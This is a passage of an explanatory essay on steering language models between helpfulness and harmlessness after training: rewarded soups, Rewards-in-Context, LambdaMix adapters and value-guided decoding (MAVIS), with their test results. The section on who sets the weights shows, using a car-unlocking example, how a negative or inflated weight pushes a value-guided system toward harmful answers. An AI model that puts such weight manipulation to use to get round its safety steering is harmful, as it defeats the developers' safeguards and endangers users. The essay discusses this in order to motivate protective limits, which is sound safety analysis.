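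Training on separate rewards doesn't make a finished language model readable or adjustable in the sense Byrnes wanted. Each update combines the rewards into a single change to the network's parameters, and no group of parameters belongs to helpfulness or to harmlessness. Developers can still run their reward models on a finished answer, but the scores only predict how people would judge it, and developers can't learn from them why the language model wrote it. Changing the weights on the rewards has no effect on the language model until developers train it again, unless they built it for a method that sets the weights after training. Confessions have the same limitation. The honesty reward applies only to the confession, but the same network writes both the confession and the answer, and developers can't make its ordinary answers more honest by changing the weight on that reward.

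Large laboratories have published only part of what they do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training with GRPO, and Meta's account of Llama 2 includes its data and the accuracy of its reward models. OpenAI says it judges a model's main answers on correctness, style, helpfulness, compliance, safety and more, and that the reward has to combine all of these. It doesn't say how many reward components it uses, how it weights them, whether it adds them up or combines them another way, or whether any value function predicts them separately. OpenAI called confessions a proof of concept that it planned to scale up, so it's unclear whether it has trained any of its released models this way.

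## Changing the weights in a running language model

A children's tutor and a security researcher may want different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the methods in the previous section fix that balance before training. Researchers have tried three ways to let people choose it afterwards: averaging the parameters of several trained models, giving the reward weights to a single model as an input, and using separate value functions to correct the model's choice of each word. The third is close to Byrnes's design.

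### Averaging trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed the simplest method:

1. Make one copy of a language model for each reward.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward alone.
3. When a user chooses the weights, average the copies' parameters using those weights.

Suppose a parameter is 0.2 in the helpfulness copy and 0.6 in the harmlessness copy. A user who weights helpfulness at 0.75 and harmlessness at 0.25 gets a model in which that parameter is 0.3. The result is one ordinary model, so it runs as fast as either copy.

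It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work, because a network's output depends on them in a complicated way. Rame and colleagues hypothesize that the averaged model does at least as well on every reward as the average of the copies' scores. If the copies score (6, 2) and (2, 6), an equal mixture should reach at least (4, 4). The hypothesis held in their tests, which included summarization, image captioning and simulated walking. The copies have to start from the same pretrained model, which keeps their parameters close together.

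Rame and colleagues also trained separate LLaMA-7B models for a range of weights. These offered slightly better trade-offs than the soup when summarising news and slightly worse ones when summarising Reddit posts. In a later comparison in *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), models trained separately for each set of weights consistently did better than soups.

### Giving the model the weights

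Rewards-in-Context (RiC) trains only one model and needs no reinforcement learning:

1. Reward models score every answer in a collection of example conversations.
2. The trainers write these scores into the prompts and train the language model to reproduce the answers that earned them.
3. They ask the model for high-scoring answers, score what it writes, discard answers that fall below a threshold on every reward, and train it again on the rest.

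RiC then converts the user's weights into target scores. With two objectives, it sets the target for any objective weighted at least 0.5 to the highest score in the training data. Below 0.5, the target falls in proportion to the weight. If a user puts 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on harmlessness, the helpfulness target is the highest score and the harmlessness target is halfway between the lowest and highest scores.

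RiC took 153 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) with two rounds of the third step, compared with 623 for a soup of two models and 1,477 for five separately trained models. But the model has only learned what kind of answer tends to accompany scores like the target scores, so its answers aren't guaranteed to achieve them.

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses reinforcement learning instead. At each training step, the model receives a set of weights, writes answers and receives the weighted sum of the rewards. Over many steps it learns a policy for each set of weights, as the network of Abels and colleagues did in the mining game. The weights can go into the prompt or act on the model's parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that injects the weights into the attention layers,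 which relate the words of a text to one another.

LambdaMix combines this kind of training with parameter averaging. Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, leave the language model unchanged and add one adapter per objective. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model. With a weight of w on helpfulness, the model runs with

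parameters = base + w × (helpfulness adapter) + (1 − w) × (harmlessness adapter)

(leaving out a constant scaling factor). During training, the system picks a value of w, mixes the adapters and generates a group of answers. It standardises each reward separately, as GDPO does, and combines the results using the same w. It then updates both adapters. Unlike the copies in a soup, the adapters are trained while mixed.

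The adapters' names can be misleading. Both rewards train both adapters whenever w is between 0 and 1, so the "harmlessness adapter" may contain much that is unrelated to harmlessness. With all these methods, people can change the weights without retraining but can't see what each objective contributes to the choice of a word.

### Steering each word

Value-guided decoding leaves the language model's parameters alone and changes how the system picks words from the model's predictions. In a version called controlled decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues published in 2024, a value function reads an unfinished answer and predicts the reward of the finished one. Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *MAVIS*, use a separate value model for each objective. To choose the next word (strictly, the next token), the system:

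1. asks the base model for its most probable next words
2. has each value model predict the final score on its objective if the answer continues with each word
3. multiplies these component values by the user's weights and adds them up
4. adjusts the base model's probabilities and draws a word at random from the result.

The adjusted probability of word a after text s is

π(a | s) ∝ π_base(a | s) × exp(β [w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)])

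The symbol ∝ means the system rescales the results so the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets how strongly the values can pull the system away from the base model.

Suppose a user asks how to open a locked car without the key. The base model's reply could begin with "First", which would start the instructions, or "Sorry", which would start a refusal. The weight on helpfulness and β are both 1.

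| | "First" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probability | 60% | 40% |
| Helpfulness value | 2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness value | −1 | 1 |
| New probability if harmlessness has a weight of 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| New probability if harmlessness has a weight of 2 | 17% | 83% |

At a weight of 0.5, the value for "First" is 0.6 × e^(2 − 0.5) = 2.69 and the value for "Sorry" is 0.4 × e^0.5 = 0.66. Dividing each by their sum gives the 80% and 20% in the table. At a weight of 2, the values are 0.6 and 2.96. "Sorry" becomes more likely than "First" at a weight of about 1.2.

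The example also shows how much people can learn about the reasons for a choice. If we take logarithms, the preference for "First" over "Sorry" becomes a sum of three terms. At a weight of 2, the base model contributes +0.41, helpfulness +2 and harmlessness −4, for a total of −1.59. This is a reward difference explanation like those of Juozapaitis and colleagues, with an extra term for the base model. That term has no named components, so an observer can see how much the base model favours a word but not why.

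### Whose future do the values predict?

In controlled decoding, the values are calculated as if the base model will write the rest of the answer. They may therefore be too low for an opening that could lead to an excellent answer but that the base model rarely finishes well. Carleton and colleagues address this by training in rounds. They train each value model on answers from the base model, use it to guide the base model, and then train it further on the guided answers.

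They do this for each objective separately, so each value model scores a word as if its own objective will guide the rest of the answer, like the separate heads of the Hybrid Reward Architecture. Suppose the language model could also begin with "Well", which leaves both answers open. The helpfulness model gives "Well" a 2, as if instructions will come next, and the harmlessness model gives it a 1, as if a refusal will. With both weights at 1, "Well" scores 3, while "First" and "Sorry" score 1 each, even though an answer that begins with "Well" must still become either instructions or a refusal.

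Carleton and colleagues prove that each round improves the guided model, but their proof covers only a single objective with exact values. With several objectives whose weights add up to 1, even exact values for each objective can give a weighted sum higher than the true value for the combined objective, though never lower. In a chatbot, this may do little harm, because a word like "Well" usually only postpones the decision.

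The tests of MAVIS used much smaller value models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour to guide Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A language model acting as judge compared answers written with equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. It preferred MAVIS to a rewarded soup in 67.5% of comparisons for the smaller Llama model and 62% for the larger one. It preferred MAVIS to MO-ODPO, which writes the weights into the prompt, in only 35.5% of comparisons for the smaller model but 62% for the larger one.

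MAVIS had a win rate of only 52% against PARM, a method that guides Alpaca-7B with a single model conditioned on the reward weights. Carleton and colleagues report that MAVIS raised the helpfulness reward by 36% over PARM when only helpfulness counted. That percentage increase means little, because only the differences between helpfulness scores are meaningful.

### Comparison with Byrnes's design

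Value-guided decoding has the main features Byrnes wanted. The system learns a separate value for each objective, and people can change the weights between one word and the next without changing the policy. Carleton and colleagues also compressed their three value models into one network with three outputs, the architecture Byrnes described. With this network, MAVIS earned a higher weighted reward than a rewarded soup for five of six sets of weights, although the compression made the values less accurate.

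The design also avoids the problem of habits, because the system uses the values to choose every word. People can add an objective by training one more value model, whereas a model trained to take the weights as input would have to be fully retrained.

One difference is that each value model in the MAVIS experiments predicted how a reward model would score a text answer of at most 512 tokens, while Byrnes wanted to know why an AGI favours a plan, which may have consequences for years. If the research assistant from earlier examples wrote a command that deleted a database, a value model of this kind would predict the reward model's score for the text, not what happened to the data. Developers could instead train value models on the results of an agent's actions, but the models would then have to predict events in the world, which is much harder.

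The other difference is the role of the base model. In Byrnes's design, an agent with every weight set to zero would have no reason to prefer one option to another. With value-guided decoding, the same setting restores the base model, including the tendencies it learned in pretraining and later training. Even large weights may not overcome these tendencies. Suppose the base model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.1% and "First" 99.9%. At a harmlessness weight of 2, "Sorry" rises only to 0.7%, and it becomes the more likely word only at weights above about 4.5. If "Sorry" isn't among the most probable words that the system checks, no weight can make the system choose it. The research assistant example had the same problem, because the old policy never proposed the best plan.

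### How closely answers follow the weights

Karouzos and Aletras raised a weight from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps and measured how the model's scores changed. With LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, average helpfulness varied by 1.93 points and harmlessness by 1.98. For a model that received the weights in its prompt, as in one version of CLP, the ranges were only 0.30 and 0.38. The score that a weight was meant to raise fell in one of 20 steps with LambdaMix and in five with the prompt.

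This control depended on how LambdaMix was trained. When Karouzos and Aletras varied the adapter mixture but always rewarded an equal balance, both ranges shrank to about 0.1. The ranges were almost as small when they varied only the reward weights. Apparently, a setting has little effect unless the model has been trained on it with the matching reward.

The effects of a weight can still be very uneven. In another test, Qwen3.6-27B had to solve mathematics problems while following instructions about format, length or wording. As the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% and compliance with the instructions fell from 97.8% to 74.5%. The test accepted only answers in a required format, so some answers marked wrong may have contained the right number in the wrong place. When the same model rewrote comments to hide personal details, five of the eleven weight settings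 produced identical average scores.

Averages also hide what happens in single answers. One user prompt asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. These are the scores of LambdaMix's answers on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The model refused at the first setting and explained sales tactics at the other two. The answer it wrote with no weight on harmlessness scored higher for harmlessness than the one it wrote with equal weights.

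Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, looked at the spread of scores as well as the averages and found that the scores of MO-ODPO's answers under different weights overlapped heavily. A user who changed the weights might therefore see no difference. Carleton and colleagues likewise found MO-ODPO much harder to steer than MAVIS, even where its best answers were as good as MAVIS's.

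Xie and colleagues' remedy, MI-EPO, adds a term to the training loss that makes an answer less likely under weights other than the ones that produced it. On Alpaca-7B, this separated the scores more clearly and reduced their spread under fixed weights from 0.62 to 0.29. A third measure, the average weighted sum of the rewards, rose from 0.82 to 1.01. Xie and colleagues treat this as a sign that answers match the requested weights, but a model that ignores the weights can score higher than one that follows them. A model that always scores (1, 1) gets 1 for any weights that add up to 1. A model that scores (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) as the weights shift from the first objective to the second follows them closely but averages 0.83.

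Researchers know less about whether changing one weight disturbs other qualities, because they mostly measure the objectives they steer. In tests with three objectives, Yang and colleagues found that models trained on a single reward tended to excel at it and do poorly on the others. Rame and colleagues found that averaging two image-captioning models also improved some measures that neither model was trained on, though these measures resembled the training rewards.

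Carleton and colleagues measured how far steering moved the 7-billion-parameter model from its original behaviour, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence that also appears in Shelton's method. The divergence was 18.6 for helpfulness, 4.7 for harmlessness and 3.8 for humour. Steering for helpfulness changed the answers much more than steering for the other two, but the divergence doesn't measure specific changes, such as a loss of truthfulness.

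### Who sets the weights

Anyone who can raise the weight on harmlessness can usually lower it too. Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could request harmful target scores. Karouzos and Aletras recommend that developers test the available settings for harmful answers and restrict those settings where needed.

Value-guided decoding also makes it possible to set a negative weight, which is even worse. If the user in the car example could enter a weight of −1 for harmlessness, the system would favour harmful answers, and the probability of "First" would rise to 99%. This works because a value model accurate enough to steer the system away from harmful answers can also be used to find them.

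Limiting only the weight on harmlessness may not be enough. If it is fixed at 2 but the user can raise the weight on helpfulness from 1 to 3, the probability of "First" rises from 17% back to 92%. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 would prevent this, but a large helpfulness value could still outweigh a serious harm. Bao and colleagues argue that hard limits on safety, legality and privacy should apply before any trade-off. A value-guided system could do this by discarding every word whose harmlessness value is too low, then applying the user's weights to the rest. Carleton and colleagues mention several related methods, including one that keeps some objectives within set thresholds and another that maximises whichever objective is lowest, much like Byrnes's minimum rule.

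Such limits work only while the developer controls the system. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep the weights out of users' reach. A company that releases a LambdaMix model can blend the adapters into the base model at one setting and publish only the result, so users have no setting to turn down. But if it publishes a base model with separate value models, anyone can run the base model without them, so the base model needs its own safety training.

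Rame and colleagues argue for letting users choose the trade-offs, because if developers fix them before training, the model reflects the developers' priorities and people with other values have no say. Personal settings could serve under-represented groups better, but could also reinforce users' biases and narrow the information users see. Rame and colleagues therefore support "personalization within bounds", a phrase they take from earlier work.

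Someone still has to set the bounds. Bao and colleagues point out that the organisations with the most computing power, data and authority have a disproportionate influence on whose preferences models learn. Those organisations usually also supply the reward models. A user may be able to change the weight on harmlessness, but would still be relying on the definition of harm chosen by the people who trained the harmlessness model.
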